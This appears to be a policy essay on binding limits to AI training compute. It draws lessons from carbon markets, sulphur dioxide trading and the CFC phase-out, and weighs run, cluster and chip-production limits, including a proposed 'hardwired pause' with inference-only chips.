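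The theory assumes that obstacles limit how strict a rule can be when a government first adopts it. The rule may cost too much, the companies that would pay may be able to block it, officials may lack data and experience, or other countries may do nothing and take the business. The most restrictive obstacle sets the limit. Once that obstacle eases, the government can tighten the rule until the next obstacle stops it.

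An early policy can itself ease these obstacles, partly by creating supporters. In California, utilities and renewable energy companies that had grown up with earlier policies helped to defeat a 2010 ballot initiative that would in effect have repealed the state's climate rules. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls this process a "green spiral", in which a growing clean industry wins political support for policies that help it to grow further. Early policies can also lower costs, as subsidies in Germany and elsewhere did for solar panels. They also build administrative capacity. Germany's authority for the EU carbon market grew to about 160 staff, who gathered emissions data that had not existed before.

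The last premise, that these changes lead to the stricter rule, is the hardest to establish. Pahle and colleagues accept that a proper test must show that an obstacle existed, that the earlier policy eased it, and that the stricter rule resulted. A government might have tightened the rule anyway because of an election or an international commitment.

Leipprand and colleagues ran such a test on the EU carbon market. They found good evidence for the role of administration, since officials learned from the trial phase and their experience led directly to the single cap. The evidence on supporters was mixed. Some power companies came to favour a stricter market, but seven interviewees described a strong rivalry between supporters of carbon trading and supporters of renewable energy, who for years saw the market as a threat to their subsidies. Five interviewees thought auction revenue had helped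 win over finance ministers, while six thought its effect was small.

They acknowledge that they chose the EU market as a case where tightening was likely, that many of the interviewees were German, and that outside pressures such as the EU's international targets also affected the reforms. Their study is good evidence that a weak start can help, but it can't show how often this happens.

### The case against starting weak

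Companies come to depend on the concessions in a weak first stage. Leipprand and colleagues found that free permits reduced opposition to the EU carbon market by giving lobbyists something else to ask for. "All they would ask for in meetings was higher shares of free allocation", said one interviewee. But many industries still receive free permits two decades later, and the July 2026 proposal would extend them. Such concessions can end, since power companies lost most of their free permits in 2013. That was easier because power companies could pass the cost on to customers and had few foreign competitors.

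The supporters a first stage creates may also oppose the second. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy industry resisted a stricter carbon price that would have replaced its subsidies. They call such outcomes "bad lock-ins".

An early step can create opponents as well. Generous subsidies for renewable power became so expensive in Spain, the Czech Republic and several other countries that governments cut them sharply, in some cases for projects already built. Legal Planet's *On Carbon Pricing and Mass Climate Movements* (2024) argues that a carbon price is a poor first step because its costs are so easy to see. Canada's fuel charge and Australia's 2012 carbon price fit that argument. Subsidies do not guarantee success either. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) describes the American experience of implementing the large 2022 package of clean energy subsidies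 as mixed, and notes that some former Biden officials now want to return to carbon pricing.

A weak rule also uses up time and political effort. Politicians can point to it as proof that they have acted, and a fight over a small measure may leave little appetite for a larger one. Australia's loose baselines lasted seven years, until a change of government led to tighter ones. The Safeguard Mechanism therefore only partly supports the theory. The first stage left Labor with a working law and a list of regulated sites, but there is little sign that it created demand for stricter limits.

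Delay would do more damage to limits on compute than it did to limits on carbon. The EU took eight years to move from national caps to a single falling cap. If algorithms kept improving at the rate mentioned earlier, a ceiling on training runs left unchanged for that long would end up allowing models that would have needed over a thousand times as much compute at the start. Nobody knows whether that rate would last, but even a much slower one would undo a ceiling left unchanged while its supporters organised.

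### What the schemes that tightened had in common

| Scheme | Who pays directly | Can households see the cost? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market for power and industry | About 10,000 sites, plus airlines and shipping | Partly, in power bills | Tightened three times; slower cuts proposed in 2026 |
| EU market for heating and road fuel | Fuel suppliers | Yes | Postponed before it began |
| Australia's 2012 carbon price | 348 companies and other organisations | Yes, in power bills | Repealed in 2014 |
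| Australia's Safeguard Mechanism | About 200 industrial sites | Hardly | Tightened in 2023 |
| Canada's industrial price | Large industrial sites | Hardly | Rose from C$20 to C$95 |
| Canada's fuel charge | Fuel suppliers | Yes | Cut to zero in 2025 |

All three schemes that tightened apply to large emitters that a regulator can list and inspect. This makes a rule easier to run, but Australia's 2012 carbon price also had only a few hundred payers and was still repealed.

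Whether households notice a scheme's costs separates the successes from the failures better. The Safeguard Mechanism sets no individual limits for the power stations that supply Australia's main grids, so it barely affects household bills. The EU market does raise power prices, but for much of its first decade permits were so cheap that few people noticed the effect. The leaders' request in March 2026 for relief on electricity prices suggests that as a scheme becomes stricter, its costs become more noticeable and it loses some of this protection.

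Each of the three also had a schedule that made the rule stricter every year unless someone stopped it. How reliable such a schedule is depends on who can stop it. Canada's fuel charge had one too, but the cabinet ended the charge by order. To slow the tightening of the EU's cap, the Commission has to propose a law, and both the European Parliament and a large majority of member states have to approve it. This gives companies that have invested in cleaner production time to object.

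Finally, the regulators had data from the first stage. The EU could set a credible cap only after it had learned what companies actually emitted, and Australia had years of reports from each large site before it began to cut the baselines. Reports on large training runs, like those the EU AI Act requires, could provide similar data for a later ceiling on compute. They would need to cover runs well below the size a government might later want to forbid. Otherwise, the government would have to set the ceiling without knowing how many developers would be affected.

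## What a limit on training compute would count

A limit on training compute works only if the developer and the regulator get roughly the same figure for the compute used. The main part of training is fairly easy to count, but the work before and after it is harder. A developer close to the limit would have good reason to keep as much of that work as possible out of the official total.

### The basic calculation

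Engineers estimate the compute for a training run with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token, which in some models are only a fraction of the total.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

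Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens. The run takes about 10^26 FLOP by the formula. The developer has 100,000 chips, each with an effective speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI chips. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

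A regulator could check the developer's figure by multiplying the number of chips by their effective speed and the length of the run. The two figures will differ a little. For example, some developers recalculate intermediate results to save memory, which adds operations that the developer's formula leaves out. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so the law would have to state whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

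The largest runs are now bigger than this example. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. At the speed assumed above, that is roughly 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or more if the chips were faster.

### What belongs in the total

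After the main run, developers usually train a model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Barnett (2025) noted in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that this later training generally used much less compute than the main run, but that this might change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning.

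Compute for reinforcement learning is hard to count because much of it goes to running the model. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. If a developer generated a hundred attempts of equal length and trained on only one, about 3 per cent of the compute would count towards a limit that covered only the learning.

One company may continue training a model that another company developed. A simple rule would count all the compute used to train the same set of parameters, whoever paid for it. This would also stop a developer from halting a run just below the ceiling and resuming it as a new one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues add a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, so a company could not make large changes even to a model well within the main limit.

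**Synthetic data** is training material written by another model. A model with 10^12 active parameters uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write 10^12 tokens. That is 2 per cent of a 10^26 run, but twice the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. If the developer trains ten models on the same text, a regulator enforcing a per-run ceiling could add the full amount to each run. Under an aggregate cap, the regulator should count it once, because adding it to every run would count the same work ten times.

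In **distillation**, a developer trains a model to imitate the output of a larger, more capable one. American companies have tried to stop Chinese rivals from distilling their models, as The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports. A small model with 5 × 10^10 parameters, trained on 2 × 10^12 tokens of such output, needs 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula. The larger model may have needed 10^26 FLOP. If the law ignores the larger model's compute, developers can pass on some of its abilities in a run that looks modest. If the law includes it, even a harmless model small enough for a phone could exceed the ceiling, and its developer may not know the larger model's total. No counting rule solves this well, and a direct restriction on distilling from the largest models might work better.

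A per-run ceiling can treat a discarded run as separate from the next one, because a failed run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP does not make the next model more capable, except through what the staff learned from it. An aggregate cap has to include discarded runs. Otherwise, developers could label any run an experiment and decide afterwards whether to keep the result.

The largest gap is **inference**, the running of a finished model. Many recent models give better answers when they spend longer on a problem, such as by writing out long chains of reasoning or making several attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that uses inference heavily. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a model could fall far below a training limit and still have the capabilities the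 limit was meant to restrict.

Adding inference to the training total would create a different problem, because the total would grow as people used the model, even though the model became no more capable. An answer of 10,000 tokens from a model with 10^12 active parameters takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, so five billion such answers would take as much compute as a 10^26 FLOP training run. A limit on the compute for any one task would make more sense, but the regulator would then have to monitor how people use models.

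### Regulating runs, clusters or chips

A law could avoid some of these problems by regulating something other than the training run, such as the cluster, a group of connected chips that can work on the same job. The law would then limit speed, in FLOP per second, and a regulator could check compliance largely by counting chips. Barnett's example is a limit of 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each owner, which would allow five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s.

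Limiting computing speed also limits how much training anyone can do in a given time. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for clusters larger than 16 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which they would start monitoring training runs, and five years to reach their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Small unmonitored clusters are therefore a minor risk as long as each works alone.

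Developers could try to link several permitted clusters over the internet, a method known as distributed training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests responses such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size. A lower maximum would bring more owners under the rules and make enforcement more intrusive.

Cluster rules also affect people who don't intend to train a frontier model. A company serving an existing model to millions of customers may need as many chips as one training a new model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* addresses this by proposing to regulate how companies divide their compute, requiring each to spend at least a set share on inference for outside customers. If that share were 100 per cent, training would stop but customers would keep their service. The regulator would still need to distinguish training from inference,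 but it would not have to decide where one training run ends and another begins.

The third option is to regulate the production of chips that can train models. The United States already restricts who may buy advanced chips, and in November 2026 it announced that data centres would need a licence to rent computing power above a certain threshold to Chinese clients, according to The Korea Times. A production limit would restrict the number of chips made rather than who can use them.

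This matters most during a long pause, because a ceiling on training runs does not stop factories from making more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two rival countries, points out that growing compute would let a secret programme catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. If a country's chip stock doubled every year, one per cent of it would be sixteen times as powerful after four years. A rival willing to let that country hide one per cent at the start might no longer be willing by then.

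| What the law limits | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Closest to the activity that causes concern | The developer and regulator must agree on what counts |
| Cluster | The regulator can count chips | It also affects companies that only run models, and developers may link small clusters |
| Chip production | Few factories to watch | It does nothing about chips that already exist |

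### The "hardwired pause"

In early October 2026, 26 researchers from several disciplines published a detailed plan for a production limit, which they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make **inference-only chips**, which can run approved models but are of no practical use for training new ones.

Chips could be designed to run models but not train them, because training requires operations that inference does not. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict those operations and specialise in the ones needed to run a model. In one version, the factory builds an approved model's parameters into the circuits. Training means changing the parameters, so nobody could train a different model on such a chip. Some such chips already exist, but few companies want hardware tied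 to a model that will soon be out of date. The chips would be a better investment if there were no new frontier models.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who helped write the plan, describe it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which also appeared in English in Mint. Existing chips would remain in use at first, but governments would register them and check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared, transparent research at internationally governed sites. The three authors think such a pause could last a decade or more.

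Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that inference-only chips could not advance frontier AI even if someone stole or smuggled them abroad. He runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI and wants an immediate, indefinite moratorium. He reports that his team's analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips.

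The plan's main strength is that its protection would grow over time, because each year more of the world's AI hardware would be unable to train a frontier model, whatever its owner wanted. Under a ceiling on training runs, by contrast, the training hardware available to a government that abandons the agreement would grow every year.

The plan is weakest at the start. Until the new chips arrive in large numbers, the pause depends on monitoring the old ones, and Fithian says the tools for this are still in development. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* likewise expects stopping production to be simple and controlling the use of existing chips to be harder. The plan also assumes that both the United States and China want to pause. Export controls have already pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips, and Alibaba's chief executive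 says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

Inference-only chips would not completely freeze AI capabilities either. Companies could still run approved models for longer to get better answers, or use them to generate synthetic data for training models on the remaining training chips. The pause would therefore do more to prevent larger models than better use of existing ones.

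The paper acknowledges other risks. Governments may lack the patience for a long agreement, and an incomplete census of chips could undermine it. The companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolists, because no new competitor could train a rival frontier model.

### Why proposed ceilings differ a thousandfold

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found specific limits in four, all from 2025: Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four proposals concentrate on verification and leave the numbers to be decided. The last column of the table applies the earlier example of 100,000 chips.

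| Proposal | Training illegal above | Licence or monitoring above | Speed illegal above | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No figure | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 9½ months |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 9½ months |

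Much of the gap between the ceilings comes from whether a proposal also requires licences below its ceiling. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals both require a licence from 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator could refuse a dangerous run long before it reached 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' treaty relies on the ceiling itself to prevent dangerous models.

The speed limits narrow the gap further. Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP per second is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. If it applies to the cluster that does the training, a developer running at 40 per cent of top speed would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would stop the developer well before the paper's ceiling on training did. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times as high, and a developer could reach the ceiling in less than ten months.

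Supporters of a low ceiling also want time to react if someone cheats. *Breakout time* is how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. *AI Breakout Time*, a forum post, argues that a higher ceiling shortens it because the violator starts closer to the dangerous level and the more capable models legally available to everyone speed up the remaining research. If this is right, a ceiling just below the dangerous level would give other governments very little warning.

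A low ceiling stops more useful work than a high one. It is also more expensive to enforce, because many more organisations can afford a training run that exceeds it. Nobody has measured how much training compute it takes to make a model dangerous, so someone who thinks that level is still far off will see little reason to accept a low ceiling.

### How better methods erode a limit

Algorithmic progress lets developers train more capable models under a fixed ceiling. It also reduces the number of chips they need for a given capability, which may eventually fit in a cluster too small to monitor. Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The nine-month doubling mentioned earlier equals a factor of about 2.5 a year, slightly below this range.

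To see what this means for a ceiling, divide today's requirement by the yearly factor once for each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would keep eight H100s busy for about a thousand years, at 40 per cent of top speed. After three years of progress, the figures would be:

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Compute needed after three years | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
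| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 37 years |
| 10 | 10^23 FLOP | 1 year |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 40 hours |

At the low estimate, the run would still need a large cluster, and a regulator could keep control by lowering the ceiling. At the high estimate, a small company could do it over a weekend if the model fitted in the chips' memory. Nobody knows whether either rate would continue for three years, and a law meant to slow the field down would make that even harder to predict. But the range is too wide for a legislator to safely choose one number and leave it in place.

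A ceiling could fall automatically, as the EU's carbon cap does, but it would have to fall much faster. Just to hold capability steady, it would have to fall by 67 per cent a year at the low estimate and 98 per cent at the high one. Some models that were legal to train one year would be illegal to train the next. Developers would fight such a schedule every year, and the ceiling would eventually restrict hobbyists and universities.

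Gains in training efficiency would also erode the hardwired pause. If efficiency improved even threefold a year, a training run that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start would need only about 1.7 × 10^21 after ten years, which eight H100s could complete in six days. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A ten-year pause therefore seems to require either much slower algorithmic progress or the removal of nearly all the old chips.

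### Would a limit slow algorithmic progress?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a strict limit might slow the progress that would weaken it. In a 2025 study, Barnett looked at 36 innovations used in the main training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many would have fitted under limits of different sizes.

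About half would have fitted under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. That is 25,000 times less than even Scher and colleagues' ceiling.

Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A limit on cluster size would have stopped some work that a limit on total compute would have allowed.

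The study could underestimate or overestimate the compute needed to develop an innovation. The true figure may be higher because published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. But these researchers had no strong reason to save compute, and under a limit they would run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may need more compute.

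Newer innovations also tend to need more compute. Among those with measurable compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A strict limit might then slow research noticeably, although under a per-run ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a researcher could still spread that total over many smaller experiments.

Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. In *The Closing Window*, he argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips, since officials might have to track researchers and interview them about their work. These measures would also lose much of their value once AI systems could do the research themselves.

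### Is compute too crude for a binding limit?

The case against binding limits is that they would further weaken the already loose connection between training compute and danger. If using more compute only triggers a reporting requirement, developers have little reason to avoid it. Under a ceiling, they would put their effort into whatever the law did not count, such as distillation, longer inference or more efficient training, a shift Barnett considers plausible. The limit could then steer research towards dangerous models that need few chips, which are the hardest kind to control. It would also forbid some large runs that posed no particular danger.

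In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that compute rules rest on the assumption that larger main training runs are the path to more capable AI. Governments made this assumption, he argues, just as evidence was growing that the approach might be reaching its limits and companies were turning to inference. Large-scale training has continued since then. If Fithian's estimate is roughly right, GPT-6 Astra took months to train on one of the world's largest clusters. But some of that time may have been spent on reinforcement learning, so the estimate does not show that Caputo was wrong about the main run.

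Heim and Koessler give the usual reply, that compute works well as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. If a model turns out to be harmless, the regulator has only done one unnecessary review. This is a convincing defence of a reporting threshold, but it does little to justify a ceiling, because a regulator cannot test a model that the law has stopped anyone from training.

A licence is a more sensible way to combine a compute limit with a regulator's judgement. Under the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre, training runs above 10^25 FLOP would receive closer review, and only those above 10^27 would be illegal regardless of the regulator's findings. Officials would still have to judge many models before training, but they could consider the developer's methods and safeguards as well as the size of the run.

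The better argument for a strict ceiling is that training is the last stage at which control is fairly easy. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive, so once a dangerous model exists, its owner could hardly prove to another government that every copy was gone. A ceiling that stops some harmless models may be justified if the alternative is to monitor every small cluster in the world.

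*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that limits on training would matter less if developers have already trained dangerous systems, and that governments would then need to focus on inference.

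## Few developers, many emitters: what the small number changes

A limit on frontier training would at first cover perhaps a dozen developers, whereas the EU carbon market covers about 10,000 power stations and factories. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers the small number an advantage of regulating compute, because governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. A small group is easier to watch and bring together, but each member has more to lose and more influence over the rules.

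### Counting the developers

By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, had identified 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from twelve developers. Epoch AI's data up to December 2025 include a thirteenth developer, Alibaba.

| Country | Developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
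| China | Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu |
| France | Mistral |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. Some of the other companies are hardly competing at the frontier. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, and Aramco's one model only just passes 10^25 FLOP.

Far fewer developers have passed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch puts xAI's Grok 3 at about 3.5 × 10^26 and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. Its mid-2025 list had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra would add OpenAI, for a total of three developers, all American. The true number is probably higher, because Epoch has no estimate for many leading models, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

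All these figures are rough, because most developers do not publish their training compute and Epoch AI often estimates it from a model's test scores. Epoch considers the estimates it labels "speculative", such as the one for Claude Opus 4, accurate only to within a factor of 30. Training that model could have taken anything from 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, to 4.5 × 10^27. Epoch also lists 22 models that may exceed 10^25. Even if each of those came from a different developer not already counted, the total would be 35 developers, about a tenth of the number of organisations that paid Australia's carbon price.

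### What a short list makes easier

With so few developers, a regulator could assign a permanent team to each. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law by the American advocacy group ARI, recommends this approach, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The plan would cover only developers that have started a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

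Such supervision needs few staff in total but many per company. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They still wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, or 7 to 20 for each company. Germany has about 160 staff to run its part of the carbon market, which covers well over a thousand sites. Officials can read a chimney monitor from their desks, but they need skilled testers to judge whether a model is safe. A simple limit on compute would need fewer testers, since the regulator would only have to check the amount used.

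Negotiation is also simpler. Eleven of the thirteen developers are American or Chinese, so two governments could bind most of the field. The voluntary accord of September 2026 showed that the companies are easy to convene. But having few parties helps much less with a deal that requires some of them to give up their main product than with one that everyone wants.

A third claim, that a cheat would quickly stand out, is doubtful because a company's total computing capacity does not show whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. Outsiders do know roughly how much hardware the main developers have, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes new estimates for five of them. But the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a regulator that watched only them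 would miss most of it. Watching the chips' owners would help, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the total.

The speed of training is a bigger problem. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs a month (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP each). If it put all its chips on a single job and lost no efficiency, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a week. Lee expects a Microsoft site to manage 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to reach 10^26 FLOP to about 15 hours. A regulator that relied on monthly reports or on rivals' suspicions would learn of the run only after the model had been trained.

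The most defensible claim is that households would pay no direct charge. A training limit could still affect them by making AI services more expensive or lowering the price of shares held by their pension funds. But these costs would not appear as a separate charge on any bill, so opposition would come mainly from the companies.

### Sulphur dioxide: the largest plants first

The United States has run a staged scheme that began with a short list of emitters. Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants was causing acid rain, so in 1990 Congress passed a law to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. The first stage began in 1995 with 110 large plants, which Congress listed by name. In 2000 the second stage extended the cap to nearly all fossil-fuel generators above 25 megawatts, more than 2,000 units in all.

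The second stage was also stricter. In the first, the government issued permits for 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel that a plant had burned in the late 1980s. In the second, the basic rate was 1.2 pounds. Companies had to measure emissions continuously. If they exceeded their permits, they paid $2,000 for each excess ton, many times the usual price of a permit in the 1990s, and gave up permits the following year to cover the difference.

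In 1995 the plants in the scheme emitted 5.3 million tons, although they had permits for 8.7 million. Companies could save permits for later years, so those that expected the second stage to be expensive had a reason to cut emissions early. By the end of 1999 they had saved more than 11 million permits. The power industry's total emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to 11 million in 2000 and 5 million in 2010.

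The scheme caused only part of the fall in emissions. Ellerman and Montero (1998) found that cheaper rail transport had already led many plants to switch to low-sulphur coal from the western states. Much of the later fall came as companies prepared for additional, stricter rules. Even so, the second stage began on the date set in law and brought in many times more units than the first.

Starting with the largest plants worked partly because they were also the dirtiest, so the first stage dealt with a large share of the harm. The largest training runs may not account for a similar share of the danger from AI. Saved permits would also be riskier for compute than for pollution. A power company that used ten years of saved permits at once would cause a year of heavy pollution, while a developer that did the same could train a model far larger than any before it.

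### CFCs and DuPont's change of mind

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Millions of people used the gases, but in the 1980s only five companies made them in the United States. The largest, DuPont, supplied about half the American market and a quarter of the world's.

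DuPont opposed regulation for years, though it promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, then largely gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost much more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them by choice.

In 1986 DuPont supported international limits on CFCs. Scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and American companies feared a domestic law that would not bind their European competitors. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported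 that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments then agreed to faster cuts, and industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

Historians disagree about how much substitutes contributed to this. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity, because regulation would move customers from a cheap product that anyone could make to a more profitable one that few could. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) argues that regulation drove the development of alternatives, and rejects the popular story that DuPont changed sides because it had a substitute ready.

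The dates mostly support Parson. Chemists knew of promising compounds in the 1970s, but the first commercial plants for the main substitute used in refrigerators opened only around 1990, after the treaty. DuPont had said in 1986 that substitutes could be available in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can lack a finished product and still expect to be good at making one.

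The concentration of CFC production clearly helped. Once DuPont, the largest producer, had changed its mind, governments could go further without fearing a shortage of alternatives. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. Google and Meta also have large businesses outside AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on it almost entirely.

The analogy is even weaker when it comes to substitutes. A refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold and does less damage to the ozone layer. But a method that gave a model the same abilities with less training compute would preserve the dangerous abilities too. A developer with unusually efficient methods might support a ceiling for the same reason DuPont supported limits on CFCs, though the public would benefit much less.

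### How a few companies can shape the rules

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Five companies that would each save billions from a weaker rule will all hire lobbyists, whereas most of 10,000 companies that would each save a little will leave the lobbying to others.

Even the sulphur dioxide law contains favours for particular regions. Power plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio received 200,000 extra permits a year in the first stage. Congress also set aside up to 3.5 million permits, mainly to reward companies that installed equipment to clean their smoke. The equipment let them keep buying high-sulphur coal, which protected miners' jobs. In the second stage Congress fixed the total, apart from a temporary bonus, so most favours for one company meant fewer permits for the rest, and companies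 had a reason to oppose one another's requests. An aggregate cap on compute would have the same advantage, but a per-run ceiling would not, because raising it helps every large developer at once.

When there are few developers, each can also do a lot of damage by refusing to take part. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code, xAI signed only one of its three chapters, and the main Chinese companies stayed out. These decisions did not release them from the AI Act. A binding law applies without the consent of those it covers, which is one of the better reasons to want one. But a large developer can still sue, withdraw its products from the country or threaten to move, and its rivals will ask why they should hold back while it carries on.

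**Regulatory capture** happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. In the best-known version of the argument, the economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A developer with hundreds of lawyers can cope with a complicated licence that a start-up can't. If a government gave out free compute permits according to past use, the leading companies would receive most of them and newcomers would have to buy permits from their rivals.

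CFCs are an example of the money at stake. The American government divided production quotas among the five producers according to their past output. As the quotas shrank, the price of CFCs was bound to rise, so the producers could expect a windfall from a rule meant to phase out their product. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover some of that windfall.

Capture can also leave the rules too weak. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Regulators are especially vulnerable to capture because most of the technical knowledge is inside the companies. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law. ARI would let developers advise on safety standards but have the government decide them. It would also have government staff do all the inspections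 at first, and bring in private inspectors only once the market for them was strong enough to resist capture. In the final phase, the developer would choose one inspector for each type of risk and the government would choose another, because an inspector who depends on the developer for work has a reason to be lenient.

The capture argument is strong against free permits and elaborate licences. It is weaker against a ceiling below what the leading companies already use, because those companies would lose the most from it. But they would gain something if they could keep selling larger models they trained before the ceiling took effect, which no newcomer would be allowed to match.

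### Trading permits among five companies

Economists often measure concentration with the **Herfindahl index**, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. Suppose five developers use 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of all the compute under a cap:

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250

A market of 100 companies with equal shares would score 100 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

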